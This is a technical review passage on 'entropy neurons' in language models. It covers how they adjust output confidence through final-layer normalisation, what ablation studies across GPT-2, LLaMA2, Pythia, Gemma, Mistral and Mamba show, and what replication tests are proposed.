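Neuron 23.417 raises the model's confidence in repeated text, though it lowers it in ordinary text. Clipping the neuron in repeated text tended to increase the loss on tokens the model had predicted well and reduce the loss on those it had predicted badly, the opposite of the result for neuron 11.2378.

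Because this neuron promotes rare tokens, it sharpens a prediction that already favours a rare word. Repetition lets a model predict rare words with high confidence, which may explain the reversal. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test this, but one could by separating the repeated tokens by frequency.

### Answers copied from retrieved documents

The tests so far measured next-token prediction, mostly in GPT-2 Small. Kuleshova and colleagues looked for the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model then has to copy facts from the documents, but the question rarely repeats their text word for word.

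One experiment used questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, that the model answered correctly and with strong induction-head activity. Ablating the top five induction heads increased both loss and entropy more than ablating random heads did. In a related test on responses with strong induction-head activity, ablating the same heads reduced the activations of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, while ablating random heads left the median activation nearly unchanged.

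Induction heads therefore lower entropy by supporting the copied answer and raise it by activating entropy neurons. The first effect is evidently larger, since ablating the heads raised entropy overall.

Kuleshova and colleagues also found that ablating 30 candidate entropy neurons lowered entropy, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. They chose the candidates by low LogitVar alone and did not repeat the test with the normalisation scale frozen. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons raise entropy in larger models and on a more realistic task, but it does not show how much of the effect comes through normalisation.

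Many systems use high entropy as a warning that an answer may be invented. If entropy neurons raise the entropy of correctly copied answers, these systems will give false alarms. Kuleshova and colleagues propose multiplying the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, so that a correctly copied answer gets a lower warning score.

The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented answer scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one (0.5 is chance). For Llama 2 13B on questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, the new score reached an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the response's highest token entropy. But the measure of induction-head inactivity alone had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73 across four settings. Most of the improvement could therefore come from detecting whether the model copied from the document, even if entropy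 neurons did not cause the false alarms.

### Prompts that contradict stored knowledge

A stronger claim is that entropy neurons help determine whether a model relies on its prompt or on what it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". For the false statements, they chose answers that the model considered very unlikely. They classified the model's response as contextual if it was "Italy", as stored knowledge if it was the model's usual answer, "France", and as undefined otherwise.

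They selected a few final-layer entropy neurons in each of five models (12 in Phi-1.5) and set their activations to the average over all the prompts. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons, each set the same size as the entropy neuron set. The table gives the results, with the control averages in brackets.

| Model | All answers that changed category | Percentile among random sets | Undefined to contextual | Stored to contextual |
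|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The shift from undefined to contextual answers supports this in four of the five models. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama 3, the entropy neurons had a larger effect than nearly all the random sets of neurons, although the random sets matched them only in number, not in the size of their output weights. The evidence is weaker for Pythia and Mistral.

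The results don't support the broader idea that the neurons settle conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge. If the neurons did this, removing them should often change the stored answer, "France", to the prompt's answer, "Italy". In Phi-1.5, only 0.4 per cent of stored answers changed this way, against 0.2 per cent for the controls. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, the change was less common than in the controls. Only Mistral showed a clear increase, and it was also the model in which no undefined answers became contextual.

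Ablation also moved undefined answers towards stored knowledge. This happened to 3.1 per cent of undefined answers in Llama 3 (control 0.1 per cent) and 1.1 per cent in Phi-1.5 (control 0.2 per cent). The neurons may therefore affect uncertain answers in general, with copying as one possible outcome.

The undefined category makes this harder to judge because it can include answers drawn from stored knowledge. Llama 3 answered "Burns" when the prompt claimed that the capital of Harney County was Taiwan. Burns is the county seat, but the study had recorded "Oregon" as the model's stored answer, so "Burns" counted as undefined. Some changes from undefined to contextual may therefore be cases where the prompt's answer replaced one from stored knowledge.

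These answers are also a problematic way to study how entropy neurons regulate confidence, because the models always chose the most probable token at each step. Llama 3 and Mistral use RMSNorm, so a change in the final normalisation scale multiplies every logit by the same number and can't change which token ranks first. Any changed answer in these models must have come from the neurons' small direct effect on particular tokens. In models with LayerNorm, the constant β could also change the order of tokens with similar logits.

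The ablation therefore measures a side effect of the neurons more than their main function. A better test would measure the probability of "Italy" with and without the scale frozen.

The results also depended heavily on the value used for ablation. Setting each neuron to its average activation changed 0.5 per cent of Llama 3's answers, while setting it three standard deviations above average (or at its maximum, if that was lower) changed 99.5 per cent. In GPT-2, using the average changed 0.3 per cent of answers, while using each neuron's most common value changed 93.8 per cent. The GPT-2 result is odd, since one would expect a common value to be relatively harmless.

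Ablating a set of neurons by fixing their values can put the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Each neuron may reach its assigned value on some prompts, but the whole set may never reach those values at the same time. Even a neuron's average can be a value it never takes. Both the small effects of fixing the neurons at their averages and the huge effects of fixing them at other values are therefore hard to interpret as the neurons' normal contribution.

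### Confidence after instruction tuning

Chat models have usually had further training on instructions and human preferences, which can make their confidence less reliable. One simple explanation would be that this training alters the entropy neurons.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the last-layer neurons of base models with those of their post-trained versions. The researchers took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. In five comparisons within the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the base and post-trained models shared 8 to 10 of these neurons. For the shared neurons, the ratio of the weights' length to the logarithm of LogitVar differed between the two models by less than 1 per cent of its average value in four comparisons and by about 2 per cent in the fifth.

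The researchers conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. The results rule out a large change in the output weights, but a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it fires, and the comparison doesn't include activations or ablations. Further training could make the same neuron fire less often by changing its input weights or any earlier layer.

Changes elsewhere in the residual stream could also alter an unchanged neuron's effect. In the earlier example, a hidden part of length 17.3 halved the logits when the visible part had length 10. If training doubled the visible part to 20, the same hidden part would multiply the logits by 20/√(400 + 299), or about 0.76, shrinking them by about a quarter instead of a half. Testing whether entropy neurons contribute to the change in confidence would require ablating them in both versions of a model on the same prompts.

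*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that ordinary pretraining will often produce well-calibrated answers, because a systematically overconfident model can reduce its loss by becoming less confident. Supervised fine-tuning with the same loss preserves this incentive. Reinforcement learning and preference training use other objectives, so the theory doesn't predict calibration from them, although it doesn't rule it out. This could explain how a model loses calibration while its entropy neurons remain almost intact. The neurons could still adjust confidence, but training would no longer reward adjustments that improve calibration.

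*BaseCal* describes two ways to use the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. One runs the tuned model's response through the base model and uses the average token probability as the confidence. The other trains a small projection from the tuned model's final-layer vectors to those of the base model, then applies the base model's output layer. The paper reports an average reduction of 42.9 per cent in expected calibration error across five datasets and three model families. The projection's success suggests that the tuned model's final-layer vectors retain information about how confident the base model would have been, but it doesn't identify which neurons or heads changed.

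### Confidence before the final layer

Most of the adjustment may also happen before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked calibration through the 32 layers of Phi-2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After each layer, they applied the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream, as if the model ended there. This technique, the logit lens, gives a provisional prediction.

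Accuracy rose from layer 22 and levelled off at around layer 26. Calibration error kept increasing until about layer 28, then fell through the last layers while accuracy stayed nearly constant. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, and they found similar trends in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The phase was less clear on reasoning tasks, where accuracy kept rising gradually.

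The model would not normally output these provisional predictions. A vector at layer 28 may look overconfident partly because later layers have not yet added information the final output needs. Still, the result is consistent with Katz and Belinkov's finding of similar high-weight neurons in each of GPT-2 Medium's last six layers. A search of only the last MLP could miss neurons that begin the correction earlier.

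Joshi and colleagues also removed the smallest 5, 10 and 15 per cent of singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration improved in some layers and worsened in others. They took this as a sign that the null space plays only a supporting role. But normalisation comes before the unembedding matrix, so this test leaves the mechanism of entropy neurons intact and removes only their direct effect, which was already tiny. A test of the mechanism would have to remove the null-space component before normalisation or freeze the normalisation scale.

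In their second experiment, the researchers looked for a direction that improves calibration. They measured the change that each of the last three layers made to the residual stream, scaled the three changes to equal length, and averaged them. Adding a small multiple of this average to the stream reduced Phi-2's calibration error without reducing its accuracy. They computed the direction from the humanities questions in MMLU, but it also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Most of the direction lay outside the null space.

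This is reasonable evidence for an adjustable direction in Phi-2, but not for a universal one, since the direction did not work in Mistral or LLaMA-2. It is also unclear why it works in Phi-2, because almost any large addition to the residual stream can shrink the other logits through normalisation. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on this particular direction.

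### Entropy and correctness in reasoning

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons" that predict, before a model begins its answer, whether the whole solution will succeed. Next-token entropy doesn't measure this directly. On mathematics and science questions, the neurons predicted correctness better on average than the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, question length, or a linear probe trained on the full hidden state. The comparison covered four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

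The same study describes a neuron in layer 5 whose activation drops when the model makes an error after a confident start. These neurons carry information about confidence, whereas entropy neurons change the confidence of the output. A model could use value neurons to control entropy neurons, but the fact that value neurons predict success is not evidence that it does. One way to test for such a connection would be to ablate the value neurons and check whether the entropy neurons' activations change.

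*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) gives a more direct reason not to treat low entropy as a sign of correctness. The researchers had two Qwen3 base models each answer 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems. They then picked 32-token stretches with high or low average entropy in each response and had the model generate the rest again from there. Wrong answers tended to stay wrong when the model restarted from a low-entropy stretch. The model was confidently repeating the same mistake, so a neuron that lowered its entropy further would have made it more confident but no more accurate.

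## Checking whether the functions recur across model families and sizes

Most of the detailed evidence about entropy neurons comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the search and the test with a frozen normalisation scale in six other models with up to 7 billion parameters. All six had some last-layer neurons that wrote mainly to the effective null space, but in three of them normalisation accounted for less than half of these neurons' effect. Studies from 2025 looked for entropy neurons in newer models but did not repeat the whole test.

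### Repeating the test in a new model

Each model has its own unembedding matrix, so researchers have to recompute the effective null space for each one. For the models beyond GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues took the 1 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values, which gave 40 of the 4,096 directions in LLaMA2 7B. A fixed percentage selects directions even when the matrix has no real null space, so researchers should plot the singular values and check that the smallest ones fall close to zero, as they do in GPT-2 Small.

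The cutoff also affects ρ, the share of a neuron's output weights that lies inside the null space. If k of the d directions count as the null space, a random direction has a ρ of about √(k/d). This is 0.1 with a cutoff of 1 per cent and 0.22 with 5 per cent, so values of ρ from studies with different cutoffs are not directly comparable.

LLaMA2 and Gemma use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(average of x² + ε) ⊙ γ

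LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's mean, so it ignores any part of a neuron's output that adds the same amount to every entry. Researchers usually remove that part from w_out in advance. In a model with RMSNorm they should leave it in, because it contributes to the scale. Stolfo and colleagues note that the rest of the test is the same.

Some newer models, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Removing one neuron then changes how this step rescales the other neurons' contributions. An ablation would have to recompute this step as usual and freeze only the final normalisation's scale.

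After selecting the candidates, researchers repeat the mean ablations on them and on random neurons from the same layer, first letting the scale change and then holding it fixed. Some of the random neurons should match the candidates in typical output size, which depends on both the length of w_out and how much the activation varies. Otherwise, a candidate may stand out only because its output is large.

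The amount of text also affects which neurons a study can detect. Stolfo and colleagues used 100 sequences of 256 tokens for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, but only 30 for Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Those 30 sequences contain 7,680 tokens from at most 30 texts. That is enough to detect a neuron with frequent effects, but it could miss one that matters only in unusual contexts.

### What would count as failure

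A replication can fail because the new model has no neurons with ρ well above chance. It can also fail if the model has neurons with the expected weight pattern, but ablating them changes the loss and entropy no more than ablating other neurons of similar size, which suggests that they lack the expected function.

If ablating the neuron changes the entropy by the same amount whether or not the scale is frozen, the neuron would be regulating confidence by some other mechanism, as token frequency neurons do. That result would support the broad claim that models have neurons for regulating confidence, but not the narrower claim that entropy neurons recur.

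Intermediate results are harder to classify. If freezing the scale removes 35 per cent of a candidate neuron's effect but almost none of an ordinary neuron's, the mechanism is present but doesn't account for most of what the candidate does. No study has set a minimum share for calling a neuron an entropy neuron. Researchers should choose one before running the test, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make almost any result count as a success.

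A model with no entropy neurons in its last layer may still have the function, which could be spread over many neurons or carried out in earlier layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the clearest evidence of the function comes from a sparse autoencoder latent, whose signal may be the combined output of many components.

### Six models beyond GPT-2 Small

The strongest evidence that entropy neurons recur in a different model family comes from LLaMA2 7B. Stolfo and colleagues found a distinct group of last-layer neurons with high ρ whose effect depended heavily on the normalisation scale. They ablated last-layer neurons one at a time on 4,000 tokens and found that ablating neurons from this group could change the entropy considerably but rarely changed the most probable token.

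The strongest of LLaMA2's entropy neurons is 31.3228, in the last of the model's 32 layers. Like neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, it raises the entropy of the model's predictions, which limits the loss from confident errors. Clipping its high activations lowered the entropy significantly. When text repeated, LLaMA2's entropy neurons also had some of the largest activation changes in the last layer. The team did not ablate LLaMA2's induction heads, so it is unclear whether the same connection between induction heads and entropy neurons causes these changes.

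LLaMA2's MLPs are gated, so their neurons can have strongly negative activations, which clipping leaves in place. The experiment therefore shows only that high activations of neuron 31.3228 raise entropy, and negative ones could lower it in other contexts.

Normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, as in GPT-2 Small, but only about 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues describe the results for GPT-2 Medium as consistent with the others but give no percentage. Baroni and colleagues provide separate evidence for that model. After they removed LayerNorm, its top three entropy neurons no longer affected the loss.

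A share of 30 to 40 per cent means that ablating the neurons with the scale frozen still changes the loss by 60 to 70 per cent of the original amount, so these neurons must also raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. This may be because the smallest singular values, which define the null space, are not close enough to zero, so a large vector written along those directions still changes the logits directly.

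The neurons could also have smaller outputs. If the visible part of the stream has length 10 and the hidden part starts at zero, adding a hidden part of length 2 shrinks the logits by about 2 per cent, and adding one of length 4 shrinks them by about 7 per cent. Doubling the neuron's output therefore nearly quadruples its effect through the scale but only doubles its direct contribution. For a neuron with a small output, even a slight leak could account for most of the effect. Comparing the models' singular values and the sizes of the neurons' outputs would help separate these explanations.

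### The 2025 search in newer models

Tighidet and colleagues selected entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the prompt. They chose neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ. The table gives the size of the null space they used and the neuron counts, calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Model | Null-space directions | ρ of a random direction | Neurons selected |
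|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 40 of 768 (5.2%) | 0.23 | 6 of 3,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 48 of 2,048 (2.3%) | 0.15 | 9 of 8,192 |
| Phi-1.5 | 48 of 2,048 (2.3%) | 0.15 | 12 of 8,192 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 of 4,096 (2.3%) | 0.15 | about 14 of 14,336 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 of 4,096 (2.3%) | 0.15 | 10 of 14,336 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of entropy neurons. Its introduction states that they make up less than 2 per thousand of the last layer, but a later passage gives the 12 neurons selected in Phi-1.5 as 1.5 per cent. Twelve of the layer's 8,192 neurons is about 1.5 per thousand, so the percentage sign is almost certainly a slip.

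Tighidet and colleagues say they placed the cutoff for the null space at a sharp drop in the singular values. In four of the five models, the cutoff falls at the same proportion, 3 in 128. The drop is unlikely to occur at the same point in models from four developers, so they may have used a common rule for these four. For GPT-2 Small they counted 40 directions, more than three times the 12 that Stolfo and colleagues used. The wider cutoff makes a high ρ easier to reach, though requiring low LogitVar still limits the selection to neurons with little direct effect.

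The larger change was to stop requiring large output weights. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ had smaller output weights than most neurons in the layer, so the original criterion would have rejected them.

The remaining criteria, LogitVar and ρ, depend only on the direction of w_out, not its length. A neuron with a short w_out that points into the null space scores as well as one with a long w_out, but it can't increase the norm of the residual stream by much. Without the size requirement, a search could therefore select neurons with almost no effect on confidence.

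The length of w_out is not a reliable measure of size in a gated model, though. If we double a gated neuron's w_in and halve its w_out, its activation doubles and its contribution to the stream stays the same. Weight decay discourages very unequal lengths, so a short w_out still suggests a small contribution, but doesn't prove it. A better measure would be

reach = (standard deviation of n) × ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖x‖

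where n is the neuron's activation, V₀ contains the null-space directions and x is the final residual-stream vector. This estimates how much the neuron's output varies within the null space, relative to the length of the stream. For example, take two neurons with a ρ of 0.9 in a stream of length 100. One has output weights of length 3 and an activation with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a reach of 0.027. The other has weights of length 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20, so its reach is 0.09. The second has more influence on the scale despite its shorter weights.

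Tighidet and colleagues do not report this measure, the change in entropy after ablation, or the share of the effect that depends on normalisation. Their ablations changed some of the models' answers, but in Mistral and Llama 3 the normalisation scale can't have caused those changes. The selected neurons in all four newer models are best regarded as candidate entropy neurons.

Other studies changed the criteria in different ways, as the table shows.

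| Study | How the researchers selected neurons | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Long output weights and low LogitVar, then high ρ | Loss and entropy after ablation, including tests with the scale frozen |
| Baroni and colleagues | Length of the output weights divided by LogitVar | Loss and entropy after ablation, with and without LayerNorm |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | Low LogitVar | Entropy after ablation |
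| Tighidet and colleagues | Low LogitVar and high ρ | Changes in the model's answers after ablation |
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | The quarter with the longest output weights, then the ten with the lowest LogitVar | Overlap between base and post-trained models |

The last two rules probably select different neurons in the Llama 3 series. Tighidet and colleagues' candidates in Llama 3 8B have relatively short output weights, so many of them may fall outside the longest quarter, which is where *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* looks for entropy neurons. That paper covers the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and its finding that entropy neurons barely change after post-training may not apply to such candidates. Its rule also selects ten neurons in any model, even one that has no entropy neurons. Running both rules on the same model, then ablating every selected neuron once with the scale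 free and once with it frozen, would show which rule works better.

### Why the strength varies

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training settings explain why entropy neurons are weaker in Pythia and Gemma, but three obvious architectural differences don't explain it by themselves. The table lists the models' published designs alongside the share of the effect that depends on normalisation.

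| Model | Share through normalisation | Type of normalisation | Tied embeddings | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 80% | LayerNorm | Yes | No |
| Phi-2 | about 80% | LayerNorm | No | No |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 80% | RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 30–40% | LayerNorm | No | No |
| Gemma 2B | 30–40% | RMSNorm | Yes | Yes |

Tied embeddings, where one matrix both represents input tokens and produces logits, don't explain the range on their own, since GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B both have them and are at opposite ends. They could still help entropy neurons, because a direction that barely affects the logits would also be nearly empty in the token's starting vector. LayerNorm and RMSNorm each appear in both groups, as do gated and ungated MLPs. Phi-2 and Pythia match on all three architectural features but differ by a factor of two or more. The features could matter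 in combination, but five rows are too few to tell.

Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the smallest and largest models in the table both have shares of about 80 per cent.

Dropout is the specific cause with the best evidence. It encourages a model to store the same information in more than one place, and Stolfo and colleagues expected this redundancy to leave some directions that W_U hardly uses. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The singular values of W_U were generally lower with dropout, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest.

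Dropout lowered the smallest singular values by a larger proportion than the rest, which supports the idea that it deepens the null space. An equal proportional drop would have left the smallest directions with the same relative influence. The experiment doesn't show that dropout produces more or stronger entropy neurons, because the team compared only the unembedding matrices. Both models already exist, so someone could test this with little extra work by computing ρ for their last-layer neurons and repeating the ablations.

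Even then, comparing one pair of small models could not show how much dropout matters in other models. If Meta trained LLaMA2 7B without dropout, as developers of large models often do, dropout can't be necessary for strong entropy neurons.

Further training can also change how strong the neurons' effect is without any change to the architecture. Baroni and colleagues found that entropy neurons had a weaker effect in their control version of GPT-2 Medium. They attribute this to their choice of training hyperparameters, but did not isolate which one was responsible.

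Weight decay is a plausible candidate, but it could either encourage or discourage entropy neurons. It shrinks any part of W_U that does little to reduce the loss, which might help create a null space. It also penalises the large-norm output weights that many entropy neurons have. Training several otherwise identical models with different amounts of weight decay would show which effect is larger. Stolfo and colleagues did not explore this.

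The type of normalisation should matter more in models that do not divide the whole vector by one number. Baroni and colleagues discuss a replacement called Dynamic Tanh, which applies tanh(αx) to each entry separately. A large value in one entry then doesn't affect how the others are scaled, so a neuron can't shrink all the logits by lengthening the vector. Models trained with Dynamic Tanh should therefore have no entropy neurons of this kind. If they were still well calibrated, researchers could look for what replaced the neurons.

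### Larger, newer and mixture-of-experts models

Among the models discussed here, LLaMA2 7B is the largest in which researchers have tested whether entropy neurons work through normalisation. Attention sinks, a related phenomenon, appear in Llama 3.1 405B, and Dravid and colleagues matched neurons by activation in models with up to 30 billion parameters. Neither result shows that entropy neurons or attention-deactivation neurons exist at those sizes. Even within the GPT-2 series, the result for the 1.5-billion-parameter XL model is unclear, because ablating its top three candidate neurons apparently made the model less confident.

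A literature search found no test of entropy neurons in mixture-of-experts models or in models released in 2026. This is a large gap because many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers. The closest work is *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), which examines neurons associated with particular domains of text in six mixture-of-experts models. When the researchers selected 1 per cent of neurons for a domain, between 53 and 84 per cent of those neurons were in the tenth of experts that had the most of them. An even spread would have put about 10 per cent there. When they selected 12.5 per cent of neurons, the range was 36 to 62 per cent.

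They also checked whether a second sample of text picked out the same individual neurons or only the same experts. For example, if an expert has 1,000 neurons and the two samples pick out 50 and 40 of them, random choice within the expert would give an overlap of two on average. The actual overlap was larger than expected by chance, so specialisation was reproducible for neurons as well as for experts.

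These neurons are associated with a kind of text, and nothing follows about their effect on confidence. But the result matters for how to design a test. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a neuron adds

g_e(x) × n × w_out

to the residual stream, where g_e(x) is the weight that the model's router gives to the neuron's expert. The weight is zero if the router does not choose that expert. Suppose the router chooses an expert for one token in eight, and ablating one of its neurons changes the loss by 0.04 on those tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the change is only 0.005. To compare neurons fairly, researchers would have to average over the tokens that each expert processes.

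Regulating confidence is useful on almost any text, so entropy neurons might be more common in a shared expert, which some models apply to every token. Or each expert might have its own. Computing ρ for every expert's neurons in the last layer would be a quick way to look for either pattern. The ablations would be fairly simple. The router chooses the experts before their neurons fire, so removing a neuron in the last layer can't change which experts the model uses for that token.

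### Models without attention

Changing the architecture is a more demanding test of recurrence. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. The two models make a good pair because they are similar in size, use the same tokeniser and were trained on the same corpus, the Pile.

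Wang and colleagues compared each Pythia neuron with the Mamba unit most correlated with it and found almost no similarity. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they used 1 million tokens of web text to find the most correlated latent in Mamba, in another Pythia model trained from a different seed, and in a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia model.

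| What Wang and colleagues compared with the original Pythia latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders for a Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders for Mamba | 0.74 |

This design separates the sources of disagreement. Retraining the autoencoder alone lowered the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Changing the language model's seed lowered it by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. More than 60 per cent of Pythia latents matched about as well in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. Matching latents also tended to be at similar relative depths, so a latent in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 would usually match one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

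The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers as the second Pythia model, and so about 590,000 latents to search rather than 295,000. Searching more latents tends to produce a higher maximum correlation by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that the closest matches were mostly simple latents, such as those that fire on a single token, and that latents for more complex themes had lower correlations.

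These findings concern what activates the latents. Wang and colleagues did not test whether any of the latents regulate confidence. Mamba may also still have entropy neurons, even though they found almost no matching neurons, because matching by activation can miss entropy neurons.

Mamba has the parts that an entropy neuron needs. Each of its blocks updates the residual stream by

r′ = r + W_o (s ⊙ g)

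where s carries information from the running state and g is a gate computed from the current token's vector. Each entry of s ⊙ g therefore behaves much like a gated neuron's activation, and the matching column of W_o acts as its output weights. After the last block, Mamba normalises the stream and applies an unembedding matrix. Researchers could compute LogitVar and ρ for the columns of the last W_o, ablate the best candidates, and freeze the final scale, just as in a transformer.

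They could also use repeated text. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba copies repeated sequences with a circuit similar to the induction circuit in transformers, except that Mamba often writes a token's information into the running state one position later. If some units in the last block raised entropy through normalisation during copying, this would be strong evidence that the function does not depend on attention. Attention-deactivation neurons can't exist in Mamba in the same form because it has no attention heads to switch off.

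### Which functions researchers have tested in which models

In the table, "found" for entropy neurons means that ablation or removal of LayerNorm supported the normalisation mechanism. "Weaker" means that the mechanism accounted for less than half of the effect, except for token frequency neurons, where it means that they had less influence than entropy neurons. "Candidates" means that researchers selected neurons by their weights without testing that mechanism. The evidence for prediction and suppression neurons comes only from output weights. "Untested" means that we found no test.

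| Model | Entropy | Token frequency | Prediction and suppression | Attention deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Found | Found, but weaker | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-2 Medium | Found | Untested | Found | Found in six neuron-head pairs |
| GPT-2 XL | Tested, result unclear | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Pythia 410M | Weaker | Found | Found | Untested |
| Pythia 1B | Weaker | Found | Found | Untested |
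| Pythia 1.4B | Candidates | Untested | Found | Untested |
| Phi-1.5 | Candidates | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Phi-2 | Found | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Gemma 2B | Weaker | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Gemma 2 2B | Found for an SAE latent | Untested | Similar SAE latents found | Untested |
| LLaMA2 7B | Found | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Mistral 7B | Candidates | Untested | Untested | Untested |
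| Llama 3 8B | Candidates | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| OLMo-7B | Untested | Untested | Found, but direction often uncertain | Untested |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Mamba-130M | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not applicable |
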